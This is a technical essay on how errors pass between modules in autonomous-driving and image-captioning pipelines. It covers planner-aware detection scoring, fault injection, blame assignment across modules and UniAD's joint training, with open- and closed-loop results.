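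Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, score a detector's errors by their effect on a planner. The planner they consider gives each possible action a utility, a number for how good the result would be, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. An error can then affect the choice between two actions only by changing the difference between their expected utilities (EU). If a* is the best action in the true scene and a is an alternative, the effect of the error is

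Δ = [EU(a*) − EU(a)] in the perceived scene − [EU(a*) − EU(a)] in the true scene

Li and Yang treat an error as a vector and split it into a planning-critical part, which changes this difference, and a planning-invariant part, which does not.

As a small example, take a car 2 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3 metres wide. Its sides are 1 metre from the centre of the lane, and the planner wants another 0.3 metres of clearance. Driving on therefore has a utility of 0 if everything is more than 1.3 metres from the centre, and −10 otherwise. Stopping always has a utility of −5. The detector then misplaces a parked car by half a metre:

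| Parked car | True distance from the centre | Perceived distance | Utility of driving on minus utility of stopping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well beside the lane | 2.5 m | 2.0 m | +5, perceived as +5 | Drives on correctly |
| At the edge of the lane | 1.5 m | 1.0 m | +5, perceived as −5 | Stops for no reason |
| Sticking into the lane | 0.9 m | 1.4 m | −5, perceived as +5 | Drives on and scrapes the parked car |

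The position error is the same in every row, so a test that averages position errors would score the three cases the same. However, the error doesn't affect the planner's decision in the case beside the lane, and it reverses the decision in the other two.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) reports a similar result from a more realistic simulation. Errors of at most half a metre in the position of a vehicle in the next lane made a car brake without reason on 9 of 12 clear roads. The experimenters chose those errors to cause trouble, so random errors of the same size would probably cause it less often.

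Li and Yang also show that missing a farther obstacle can be worse than missing a nearer one. They consider a car travelling at 14 metres per second that brakes gently and needs about 30 metres to stop. The car would hit a stationary obstacle 20 metres ahead even if it detected it, but missing one at 30 metres causes a collision that braking could have prevented. Their score therefore rates the miss at 30 metres as the worst, while scores based on distance rate missing the nearer obstacle as worse.

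This ranking is reasonable if only the number of collisions matters. But a car that immediately brakes at 4 m/s² would hit the nearer obstacle at about 6 m/s instead of 14 m/s, which could save a life. A planner-based score includes the benefit of a slower impact only if the planner's designers assigned a higher utility to slower impacts. Uber's designers neglected this benefit before the Tempe crash.

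Measuring detectors this way can change how engineers train them. Li and Yang trained a detector for 15 passes through its data. The standard score tended to keep rising, but the planner-based score barely improved after the seventh pass. They also asked ten drivers to judge which of two scenes contained the more serious perception error. When Li and Yang's score and the standard score differed on this, the drivers agreed with Li and Yang's 82% of the time. The drivers favored it only 61% of the time over an older score that also used a planner, so much of the improvement seems to come from considering the planner at all.

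However, each score is valid only for one planner. A team that changes its planner has to measure its detectors again, and teams with different planners can't compare scores.

### How errors disappear on the way to the brakes

Gan, Whatmough and colleagues (2022), in *BRAUM*, inserted 14,196 errors into 23 components of the driving software Autoware over 30 days and checked whether each one reached the commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. The errors imitated flipped bits in a chip, software bugs and deliberate deception.

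None of the errors inserted into perception reached the commands. Of the errors inserted into the component that finds the car's position by matching lidar data to a map, 23% did. The figures were 69% and 81% for two components near the end of the pipeline, because they had little or nothing downstream to remove an error.

The software did recover from some of these errors. Autoware compared the camera's boxes with the lidar's and discarded camera boxes that had no match. It then combined the remaining boxes with the raw lidar points, so an obstacle that had lost its box could still appear on the planner's map. Near the end of the pipeline, a filter smoothed out sudden jumps, which removed many small errors but not large ones. Other errors disappeared only because the software wasn't using the altered value at that moment. For example, while a car is waiting to start, its software doesn't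 use signals that matter only during driving.

The perfect result for perception is limited evidence of safety, because Gan and colleagues counted an output as corrupted only if it fell far outside its normal range. A command to hold a steady speed is within that range even when there is a pedestrian ahead, so their test could detect an error that made the car swerve violently but could easily miss one that stopped it from braking. Gan and colleagues mention the opposite limitation, that a corrupted command may do no harm because the car can correct its course a moment later. Their percentages therefore measure how far errors spread through the software and can't be converted into crash rates.

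Gan and colleagues then added checks that compare a component's inputs and outputs with their recent averages. The checks rerun the component when an output looks abnormal and replace an abnormal input with a more typical value. In the most vulnerable of the components they protected, this cut the share of errors that reached the commands from 81% to 8%. Almost all the remaining failures there were false alarms, in which the check flagged a real sudden change as an error and smoothed it away. Emergency braking is also a sudden change, so such a check could weaken the braking command.

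### Errors that pass the usual tests

Random tests can make a system look safer than it is. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, tested two planners in five simulated situations, such as overtaking and turning at a junction. They first built a statistical model of a real detector's errors, then adjusted the driving system until it got through 100 random samples of those errors in each situation without a collision.

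A targeted search still found errors that caused collisions in all five situations. Most of these error patterns scored better on a standard detection measure than 99% of the real detector's results. In one left turn, the car crashed even though the detector missed the other vehicles only once in 390 detections and the positions it reported were off by an average of 6 centimetres. The errors occurred mainly when the car was close to another vehicle, and averaging them with hundreds of good detections obscured them.

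Passing 100 random tests is weak evidence that a system rarely fails, because a system that fails 3% of the time would still pass all of them about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). If an error causes a collision in one scene out of 100,000, engineers need about 300,000 random scenes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision. Running those scenes on one computer would take about two years at 214 seconds each, the time a random scene took in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

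But a targeted search can't show how often such failures would occur on the road. When Sadeghi and colleagues made small random changes to the harmful error patterns, many of the collisions disappeared, so each pattern seems to occupy only a small region of the space of possible errors. There could still be many such regions, and nobody can calculate their total probability.

In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) imitated detectors more closely and tested a planner trained on recordings of human drivers. They trained a model to reproduce the typical errors of three camera-based detectors, including missed objects, false objects, and errors that affect a whole group of parked cars together. They then searched for errors that were plausible according to the model but led the planner into a collision within the next three seconds.

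With one detector's real output, the planner planned a collision in 3.20% of scenes. With typical imitated errors, the rate was 3.36%, which suggests that the imitation was realistic. The targeted search raised the rate to 6.20%, 85% higher than with typical imitated errors. Results for the other two detectors were similar. Some errors made the planner accelerate or brake suddenly in stationary traffic. On the whole, the harmful errors were no larger than the detector's real ones.

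The 85% increase amounts to only about three extra collisions per 100 scenes, and the search could try several times in each scene to find a harmful error. The original 3.20% collision rate may also include collisions caused by the planner rather than by perception. The published comparison has no run with perfect perception, so it can't separate the two.

### From prototypes to newer planners

These percentages don't carry over to commercial robotaxis. At 176 seconds a scene, Wang and colleagues' search could simulate only about 61 scenes in three hours if it ran them one at a time. On the highway entrance, it found an average of 28.7 collisions caused by prediction alone, which at that rate is nearly one for every two scenes. The search was designed to find failures, but a system that fails so easily is a research prototype. Wang and colleagues warn that their results are certain to hold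 only for the system they tested.

A count of collisions also leaves out near misses. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a tool that inserts six kinds of false perception in a simulator and records how close the car came to the nearest vehicle. An error that regularly halves that distance is dangerous even if none of the test drives ends in a crash.

Tests on recorded traffic have another weakness. The planner in EMPERROR never drove the car, so other vehicles couldn't react to its plan, and it couldn't correct its plan a moment later. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites a more serious problem with such tests of newer, end-to-end planners. Removing the perception input barely changed their scores, because the scores depended mostly on the car's own motion. A planner could therefore appear to tolerate perception errors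 only because it wasn't using the perception input.

Inserting errors is also harder when a system's modules were trained together. These modules often pass each other long lists of numbers with no fixed meaning, so an engineer can't just edit the data to move a parked car by half a metre. Hanselmann and colleagues leave extending their method to such systems for future work.

Researchers can still corrupt the network's input. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), the jointly trained system UniAD had an average collision rate of 0.97% in simulated snow, and an older one, ST-P3, had a rate of 6.58%. When the systems adapted to the conditions as they ran, the rates fell to 0.84% and 3.43%. This kind of test measures how well the whole system recovers, but it doesn't identify which internal part made the mistake.

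Other studies changed the part of the network that handles perception. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that a jointly trained system drove more safely when its training gave more weight to detection errors that matter for safety. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found that compressing perception's output before it reached the planner made simulated driving substantially more robust. Compression may help because a learned planner given every detail can come to rely on details that only happened to accompany good driving in its training data. But losing useful information can also cause failures, as it did in the prediction step in Tempe.

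## An image-captioning system: which module is to blame

A driving simulator records where every car is, so an engineer can replace a module's output with the correct one. Many other tasks have no such record. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) instead paid online workers to correct the output of one module in an image-captioning system. They then ran the rest of the pipeline again and had workers judge the new caption.

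*From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* (2014) describes the system, which had three modules. A visual detector scored words from a 1,000-word vocabulary by how likely they were to fit the image. A language model, much simpler than today's, turned the detected words into 500 likely sentences without receiving the image. A ranker then compared the sentences with the image and chose one.

For an image with no blender in it, the system wrote "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had given "blender" a score of only 0.57. The language model combined the word with "on" and "cake" into a sentence that makes little sense and was 108th among its 500 candidates. The ranker then chose that sentence despite the low score for "blender".

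The system would not have written this caption if any one of the three modules had done better. None of them was a single point of failure here, because the bad caption resulted from all three mistakes together.

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) contrasts this system with tax software. A specification for tax software defines the correct result for each input, so if a return is wrong, an engineer can check whether the program computed the income correctly, then whether it computed the deductions correctly from that income. A captioning system has no such specification, so nobody can say exactly how low the detector should have scored "blender", or how much nonsense the language model may pass on to the ranker.

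### Correcting one module at a time

Nushi and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random from a standard collection. They counted a caption as satisfactory if most workers who judged it rated it 4 or 5 out of 5.

| Module corrected | What the workers did | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | Added or removed objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | Removed sentences that were not fluent or made no sense | 59.3% |
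| Ranker | Chose the best of its top ten captions | 73.6% |
| All three | All of the above | 86.9% |

Nushi and colleagues describe these gains as 18%, 3%, 27% and 50%, but those figures are relative to the original 57.8%. In percentage points, the gains are 10.2, 1.5, 15.8 and 29.1.

The system's designers had expected the detector to be the best module to improve, but correcting the ranker helped more. The ranker comes last, so correcting it can make up for errors in the other two modules whenever its top ten includes a good caption, as it did for 80.8% of the images. The larger gain therefore doesn't prove that the ranker made the worst mistakes. With all three modules corrected, the system did better than 80.8%, so correcting the other two probably produced good captions that the original top ten had lacked.

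The small gain from correcting the language model's output may understate the model's importance, because workers could delete its bad sentences but not write the good ones it had missed. For one image with a horse in it, the detector found the word "horse", but none of the language model's sentences described the scene, so deleting sentences could not help.

The full set of corrections cost at most $1,850, or $1.85 per image. Nearly half of that went to correcting the language model, which gave the smallest gain.

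### Entangled errors

Nushi and colleagues call errors like those behind the blender caption "entangled". One module's weakness may also stay hidden until another module improves. When workers corrected the detector's list of activities, the language model sometimes produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office", which showed that it could not build a sensible sentence around the correct activity.

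Correcting the objects alone raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, while correcting the activities alone lowered it slightly, to 57.1%. Correcting both gave 68.0%. With 1,000 images, differences of about one percentage point could be chance, but correcting the activities clearly helped very little.

The gains from correcting the three modules separately add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 from correcting them together. The modules could still affect one another substantially, because two opposite effects can cancel out in a total over 1,000 images. Captions that can be repaired in more than one way make the joint gain smaller than the sum of the separate gains, while captions that need several corrections at once make it larger.

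Engineers have to test combinations of corrections to find entangled errors. Three modules have 8 combinations, counting the one with no corrections. According to Kästner and colleagues, the driving system Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, had 18 learned models, which would make 262,144 combinations.

### A better word list and a worse caption

Correcting an upstream module can also make the final result worse, which Nushi and colleagues call non-monotonic error. One of their images shows a teddy bear wearing glasses, with a keyboard but no computer. The detector gave these scores:

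| Word | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| teddy | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| computer | 0.91 | Removed |
| bear | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| wearing | 0.87 | 1.0 |
| keyboard | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| glasses | 0.63 | 1.0 |

The original caption, "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", was wrong about the computer but otherwise reasonable. With a corrected list in which every word was right, the system produced a caption describing a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear on top of a keyboard, although there was no person in the image.

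The higher score for "glasses" probably favoured sentences that mention glasses. In the training captions, people wear glasses far more often than teddy bears do, so the language model added a person.

This tendency to prefer familiar scenes was also meant to be useful. *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* explains that knowing which words usually go together can help identify false detections. This helps the system recover from errors, but it works against the system when an image really does show an unusual scene.

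Adaptation may have contributed too. The language model was trained on the detector's noisy words and scores, and a list in which every score is exactly 1.0 may have been unlike anything in its training data. Nushi and colleagues warn generally that a module tuned to suppress upstream errors can fail in new ways once those errors are gone, an effect Lawrence described as compensation. The teddy bear example alone doesn't show how much of the change came from adaptation and how much from the bias toward familiar scenes.

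### "Changing anything changes everything"

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) had already described the same difficulty in working systems, summing it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns how much weight to give each of its inputs, so changing one input can alter the best use of all the others.

Even averaging two models' estimates can create such a dependence. If one model estimates a price £10 too high and the other £10 too low, their average is right. Correcting only the first model makes the average £5 too low.

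Sculley and colleagues also describe correction cascades. A team has a model for one problem and needs one for a slightly different problem, so it trains a small second model to adjust the first one's output. Another team then trains a third model to adjust the second one's output. For example, a company might predict delivery times by bicycle, train a correction for vans, and train a further correction for vans in snow. Repairing the bicycle model can then make both van predictions worse, because the corrections still compensate for its old errors.

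Eventually the system may reach what Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock, in which making any single model more accurate harms the whole system. They suggest training one model to handle all the cases, with extra inputs that distinguish them, or accepting the extra work of separate models. A team whose model depends on another team's output can keep using a frozen version of that output until it has tested the new one. But frozen versions go out of date, and somebody has to maintain them.

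Retraining the downstream modules seems an obvious remedy, but it doesn't always work. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, tested a system that estimates distances from a pair of cameras and uses them to detect cars and pedestrians. The upstream model measures disparity, the shift in an object's position between the two images. A simple formula turns this into distance:

distance = C ÷ disparity

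where C is a constant that depends on the cameras. A new version of the model reduced the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. After retraining, the score of one car detector nevertheless fell from 39.91 to 38.75 on a scale where higher is better, and a second detector's score also fell by about a point.

This happens because, under the formula, the same error in disparity causes a larger error in distance when an object is farther away. Suppose C is 400, with disparity in pixels and distance in metres. An object with a disparity of 40 is 10 metres away, and an error of one pixel (39 instead of 40) moves it by about 0.26 metres. An object with a disparity of 10 is 40 metres away, and the same error (9 instead of 10) moves it by 4.4 metres. The new model had a better average because it was more accurate for nearby objects, but it was less accurate for distant ones, and most of the cars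 were fairly far away. Like the detection scores that Li and Yang criticised, the upstream score gave too little weight to the errors that mattered downstream.

One of the two pedestrian detectors lost more, falling from 34.42 to 27.64, although the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new model was better. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisy data on distant pedestrians made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they left distant pedestrians out of its training, it scored higher with the new model (34.20) than with the old one (30.53), but this was only about as good as the original 34.42.

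### Ng's error analysis by parts

Andrew Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018) describes a simpler method for finding the module to work on, called error analysis by parts. For each mistake the system makes, an engineer replaces the first module's output with a perfect one made by hand and runs the rest of the pipeline. If the final answer is now right, the engineer attributes the mistake to the first module. If not, she also replaces the second module's output with a perfect one, and so on down the pipeline.

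Ng's Stanford lecture slides show a version that measures the whole system's accuracy. In this teaching example, a pipeline labels a photograph of a face, and each row keeps the corrections from the rows above it:

| Module made perfect | Accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | |
| Background removal | 85.1% | 0.1 |
| Face detection | 91% | 5.9 |
| Finding the eyes | 95% | 4 |
| Finding the nose | 96% | 1 |
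| Finding the mouth | 97% | 1 |
| Final classifier | 100% | 3 |

A team planning to spend a year on background removal would learn that even doing it perfectly would gain almost nothing. Face and eye detection offer the most room for improvement.

Which module gets the blame depends partly on the order in which the engineer corrects their outputs. Suppose a self-driving car chooses a bad path 100 times. Forty of these mistakes need the detected cars corrected, 30 need the detected pedestrians corrected, and either correction would repair the last 30. If the engineer corrects cars first, the car detector gets the blame for 70 mistakes and the pedestrian detector for 30. If she corrects pedestrians first, the pedestrian detector gets the blame for 60 and the car detector for 40. Ng acknowledges that swapping two such modules can change the results slightly and considers both orders valid. But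 when either correction would repair many of the mistakes, the change isn't slight, and it would be worth trying both orders.

Testing a module with perfect output also measures the most that a team could gain by improving it, which may be a poor guide to what a real improvement will do. The first car detector in Wu and colleagues' experiment scored 68.06 when given the true disparities, so error analysis would have strongly favored working on the disparity model. But a team that cut that model's average error by 5% could still have made car detection worse.

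### When every module is good enough

Ng's method assumes that at least one module is falling short. He also describes a pipeline in which each module does about as well as a person would with the same input, but the whole system does much worse than a person. He concludes that the fault in that case lies in how the designers divided the task.

Ng's example is a car with one module that detects cars, one that detects pedestrians, and one that plans a path from their outputs. A person given only the lists of detected cars and pedestrians would plan no better than the planner, but would do much better if she could see the road, because she would also see the lane markings. Ng recommends adding a module to detect the markings. He advises against giving the planner the raw camera image, because its task would then be much harder to learn.

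The teddy bear caption seems to be such a case. A person who received only the words "teddy", "bear", "wearing", "keyboard" and "glasses" might also imagine somebody wearing the glasses, since the list doesn't record who wears them. A more accurate detector could not supply that information. One possible design change that Nushi and colleagues mention is to let the language model use the image. The ranker had the image, but it could only choose among the sentences it received.

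### Passing on several possible answers

An interface can also lose information by passing on only the most likely answer. *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors* (Finkel, Manning and Ng, 2006) proposes a remedy for programs that analyse text in several steps. Its system considers several answers at each step, weighted by probability.

Suppose an upstream module finds three possible readings of a sentence, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The first reading leads the downstream module to answer "yes", and the other two lead it to answer "no". A pipeline that passes on only the likeliest reading answers "yes". But the total probability of "no" is

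0.35 + 0.25 = 0.6

so "no" is the better answer.

A long pipeline has too many combinations to add up in this way. Three steps with ten possible outputs each already have 1,000. Finkel and her colleagues therefore used random sampling. Their program picks one output at each step, choosing more likely ones more often, and passes it to the next step. After many runs, it returns the most frequent final answer. They reported gains on both tasks they tried, which were working out who did what to whom in a sentence and judging whether one passage implies another.

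Sampling takes more computation because the system has to run the later steps again for each sample. In the example with three readings, 50 samples would give a majority for "no" about 90% of the time, but would take roughly 50 times the work of one run. This may be more practical for a program that analyses documents overnight than for a car that has to react within a fraction of a second.

Sampling can't recover an answer if the upstream module gives it zero probability. The captioning detector could never pass on the word "guitar", for example, because "guitar" wasn't in its vocabulary. Downstream modules also have to use the probabilities well. The captioning system already passed on scores for its words and 500 candidate sentences, yet its ranker chose the sentence with the blender. Nushi and colleagues found that a common ranker mistake was choosing sentences with low-scoring words,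 and suggested giving more weight to how well a caption matches the image.

### How engineers look for the faulty module now

The three-module captioning system is outdated. Engineers built such systems for the 2015 competition, but some entries already used a single model, and today's large models can describe an image without a separate word detector. Assigning blame is still a problem wherever engineers connect several models. *OOM-RL II* (2026) still draws on Sculley and colleagues' account of entanglement to explain why a whole system's performance record may reveal little about any one model in it.

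Newer methods try to avoid correcting outputs by hand. In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) alter the input images and check whether each module still follows a rule, such as giving the same label despite a little added noise. They tested this on a rail-inspection system made of several neural networks. A test fails if any module breaks its rule, and each module's score is the share of failed tests in which it broke its own rule.

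Chowdhury and D'Souza warn against simply blaming the first module that breaks a rule, because an earlier one may have passed on a subtle error that its own rule did not cover. Their score has a similar weakness. If a detector's errors always make a classifier break its rule as well, the score assigns both equal blame for those tests, even if the classifier would have worked perfectly with correct input. Replacing the detector's output with a correct one, as Ng suggests, would show whether the classifier was also at fault.

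Ng still recommends error analysis, now for systems in which language models carry out a series of steps. His October 2025 letter, *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2*, applies his older warning to these systems. If each step works well but the whole sequence does worse than a person would, the division into steps may be too rigid. He reports that many teams are now removing fixed steps that earlier models needed to stay on track.

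## UniAD: training the driving modules together

Retraining a downstream module after every upstream change can still make the system worse, as Wu and colleagues found with their car detectors. Another way to deal with fragile interfaces is to train all the modules together so that they adjust to one another. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a system, UniAD. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), calls UniAD a conceptual turning point because its designers trained perception and prediction to support the final plan instead of treating them as separate goals.

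UniAD still has modules for tracking, mapping, prediction and planning. Some earlier end-to-end systems planned a path directly from camera images. Hu and colleagues considered that design inadequate for safety and interpretability, especially on busy city streets.

### From camera images to a planned path

UniAD starts with images from six cameras. An encoder combines them into a 200-by-200 grid seen from above, which extends 51.2 metres from the car in each direction. Each cell holds 256 numbers that describe what the cameras recorded there. Training determines what the numbers represent, so no single number has a fixed meaning such as "pedestrian".

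The modules pass each other queries, which are also lists of 256 numbers. A query gets information from the grid through attention, which gives each cell a weight and adds up the cells' contents in proportion to their weights. After training, the query for a cyclist should give high weights to the cells around that cyclist.

The tracking module uses 900 queries to find new objects. Once the module finds an object, a query follows it from frame to frame. The module drops that query only after its score has stayed low for two seconds. An extra query represents UniAD's own car.

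The mapping module finds lanes, dividers, crossings and the drivable area from the camera images, so UniAD doesn't need a detailed stored map. Errors in a stored map, like the mislabelled lane edge in the Cruise collision, can't affect it, though its own mapping can still be wrong.

The motion module combines the object and map queries and predicts six possible paths for each road user over the next six seconds. It predicts everyone's movements together, including those of UniAD's own car, so the predictions can account for how road users affect one another. The occupancy module predicts which cells of the grid will be occupied over the next two seconds.

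The planning module takes the query for UniAD's own car, adds a command to turn left, turn right or go straight, and uses attention to read the grid again. It returns six positions for the next three seconds. A final calculation, which is not learned, then shifts this path away from cells that are likely to be occupied.

In Tempe, Uber's prediction step relied on a single label and lost the pedestrian's earlier positions when the label changed. The 256 numbers in a UniAD query can hold evidence about a pedestrian's movement even when the system is unsure how to classify the pedestrian. But no engineer specifies what those numbers must contain, so the evidence may be missing.

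The planner can also use the grid to get information about objects that the tracking module misses. In one recorded scene, a car approached an intersection at high speed. The tracking module missed it in one frame and found it in the next, and missed a stationary car in both. The planner's attention weights were still high at both cars' positions. Hu and colleagues present this as a recovery that separate modules could not easily achieve. The weights are evidence that information about the cars reached the planner, but they don't show that the information changed the planned path. An engineer could test that by erasing the cars from the grid and running the planner again.

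### How planning error reaches the earlier modules

During training, a program measures how wrong UniAD's outputs are and adjusts the numbers inside the modules to reduce the error. The total error, called the loss, has a term for each module:

L = L(track) + L(map) + L(motion) + L(occupancy) + L(plan)

The planning term is roughly

L(plan) = distance from the human driver's path + 2.5 × overlap with other road users

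The program calculates the overlap with the car at its real size, then twice more, with half a metre and then a full metre added to its length and width. Overlaps at the larger sizes count for less, but they penalise a path that passes too close to somebody without touching them.

If w is one of the adjustable numbers in the tracking module, the program works out how each term would change if w changed slightly:

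∂L/∂w = ∂L(track)/∂w + ∂L(motion)/∂w + ∂L(occupancy)/∂w + ∂L(plan)/∂w

Suppose raising w a little would increase the tracking loss by 0.001, reduce the planning loss by 0.003, and leave the other terms unchanged. Training the tracker alone would lower w, but joint training would raise it because that reduces the total loss by 0.002. Joint training can therefore allow a harmless tracking error in exchange for avoiding one that would spoil the plan.

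A hard label would block this process. Suppose the tracker scores an object 0.58 for "vehicle" and 0.41 for "pedestrian" and passes on only the label "vehicle". Raising the pedestrian score to 0.42 wouldn't change the label or the plan, so the planning term provides no signal to raise it. With queries, a small change upstream produces a small change in the plan, and the program can compute which direction is better.

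However, the planning error doesn't reach all of UniAD. Hu and colleagues first train tracking and mapping for six passes through the data, then train all the modules together for another 20, with the image network and grid encoder frozen to save memory. The planning error therefore changes the tracking, mapping, motion and occupancy modules, but not the encoder that produces the grid they all depend on. If the encoder blurs a distant cyclist into the background, the resulting planning error can't correct the encoder.

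### What the added modules contributed

Hu and colleagues tested UniAD on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. UniAD planned a path from the recorded images, and they compared it with the path that the human driver took. They also counted how often the planned path would have hit another road user. To measure what each module contributed, they trained versions with some of the modules left out:

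| Version | Average distance from the human's path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning alone | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| Separate output modules on shared image features | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Tracking, mapping, motion and planning | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| All five modules | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

Adding the occupancy module cut collisions by 40% but barely changed the distance between the planned path and the human driver's. Some of this gain probably came from the final calculation, an explicit rule that moves the path away from occupied cells. In a separate comparison, that calculation reduced the collision rate, averaged over the three time points, from 0.73% to 0.53% and moved the path slightly farther from the human's.

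Perception scores did not improve much. The tracking score was 0.348 when Hu and colleagues trained tracking alone and 0.358 with all five modules, while the lane score fell from 0.305 to 0.302. Adding the planner to the other four modules increased the average error in predicted motion from 0.710 to 0.728 metres. These results are consistent with modules that serve the plan at some expense to their own scores, but they don't prove it. A direct test would keep all five modules and block only the planning error from reaching the first four. The comparisons don't include this test, so they can't separate the benefit of training through the interfaces from the benefit of giving the planner more information.

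The full UniAD was on average 1.03 metres from the human's path and had a collision rate of 0.31%. Both figures were less than half those of ST-P3, an earlier camera-based system (2.11 metres and 0.71%). But ST-P3 was a weak benchmark because its code used some incorrect reference paths (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*). An older system that used lidar had already reached a collision rate of 0.33%.

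### A good score without cameras

Li and colleagues also tested a small network called Ego-MLP that received no images. Its only inputs were the car's own speed, acceleration and yaw angle, which together they call ego status, and the driving command. They compared it with several versions of UniAD, leaving out UniAD's final collision-avoiding calculation:

| System | Average distance from the human's path | Collision rate | Rate of hitting the road's edge |
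|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD without ego status | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD as released, with ego status used to build the grid | 0.66 m | 0.62% | 1.72% |
| UniAD with ego status sent to the planner as well | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |

A network that could not detect pedestrians did as well as or better than every version of UniAD on the two usual measures, distance and collisions.

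Ego-MLP could do this because 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, and because the car's current motion already reflects the human driver's decisions. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and slowing by 2 metres per second every second will, three seconds later, be

10 × 3 − ½ × 2 × 3² = 21 metres

farther along the road. The calculation works equally well whether the driver is slowing for a red light or a child. A network can therefore get credit for reacting to the child when it has only copied the driver's braking.

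Li and colleagues then tested VAD, another jointly trained system. The speed reading was closer to a single point of failure for VAD's plans than the whole perception system was. When they blanked all the camera images, VAD's detection and mapping scores fell to zero, but the average distance between its planned path and the human driver's rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, and its collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54%. When they halved the speed that VAD received and left the images unchanged, the distance rose to 3.19 metres and the collision rate to 1.71%.

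These results are stronger evidence against the test than against UniAD. UniAD hit the road's edge less often than Ego-MLP did, which suggests that its perception of the road helped. Li and colleagues also added a mapping task to a simple planner of their own. The planner's collision rate rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads but fell from 2.25% to 0.78% on turns. Only 13% of the test scenes were turns, so the average got worse and hid the benefit of mapping on turns.

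Measuring how often the road's edge was hit also exposed a problem with UniAD's final calculation, which cut the released version's collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of hitting the edge from 1.72% to 7.83%. The calculation considered occupied cells but not the road's edge, so it sometimes steered into the edge while avoiding those cells. Explicit rules are easy to inspect, but a rule that covers only part of the task can create a new failure.

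### Driving in a closed loop

All of these results come from open-loop tests, in which the system plans from a recording and its plan never moves the car. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the plan and produces the images the system receives next. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) noted that nobody had yet demonstrated UniAD in such a test.

The difference matters because small errors can build up. Suppose a planner drifts 5 centimetres to the right every half-second. In an open-loop test, every plan starts from the human driver's position, so the drift cannot exceed 30 centimetres in a three-second plan. In a closed loop, if nothing corrects the drift, the car is 1.5 metres out of position after 15 seconds and may have left its lane. It may then receive images unlike any in its training data, since careful human drivers rarely drive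 halfway out of a lane. *UniTeD* (2026) calls the accumulation of past planning errors a fundamental challenge for most end-to-end driving models. Joint training connects the modules within one moment, but errors can still carry over to the next through the car's position.

UniAD drove badly in *DriveArena* (2024), a simulator that generates realistic street scenes. It averaged 0.086 over four routes, on a score from 0 to 1 that partly depends on how much of the route the car completes. Differences between generated and real images may partly explain the low score.

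*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) collects results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of difficult situation. UniAD completed 16.36% of the routes without an infraction. Newer end-to-end systems did much better, and the best completed about 70%. UniAD's poor result therefore doesn't reflect a limit on end-to-end driving in general, although even the best system is still far from ready for the road. The results include no conventional system of separately trained modules, so they can't show whether joint training works better.

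In a comparison of seven of these systems, UniAD had the smallest average distance from the human's path but the second-lowest closed-loop score. Across the seven, distance did not correlate significantly with closed-loop score, though seven systems are too few to rule out a modest correlation. A newer open-loop score, which penalises collisions and leaving the road and rewards progress, ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as the closed-loop test (a rank correlation of 0.90). Recorded traffic still seems useful for testing if the score measures driving quality instead of resemblance to one human's path.

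### More data, and a plateau at one kilometre

Supporters of end-to-end training expect it to improve as companies collect more driving data. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a simple network, without UniAD's tracking or mapping modules, to turn camera images, the car's motion and a driving command into a path. They trained it on ten amounts of data, from 16 to 8,192 hours, and measured how far its predicted position three seconds ahead was from the human driver's.

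The error kept falling. With the largest error set to 1, it followed the curve

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^(−0.396)

Doubling the data shrinks the second part of the error by about 24% but doesn't change the constant 0.543. At 8,192 hours the curve gives an error of about 0.58, so even unlimited data would reduce that error by only about 7%. Naumann and colleagues estimated that a 5% improvement would take another 273,000 hours of driving. But this limit applies to that network, and a larger one reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours instead of 8,192.

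They then let the trained networks drive in a simulator, on two highway scenarios with little traffic. The average distance before the car left the drivable area increased until the training set reached 256 hours, then levelled off at about one kilometre, although the open-loop score kept improving with up to 32 times as much data. Neither a larger planning component nor altered training images made a difference to this distance.

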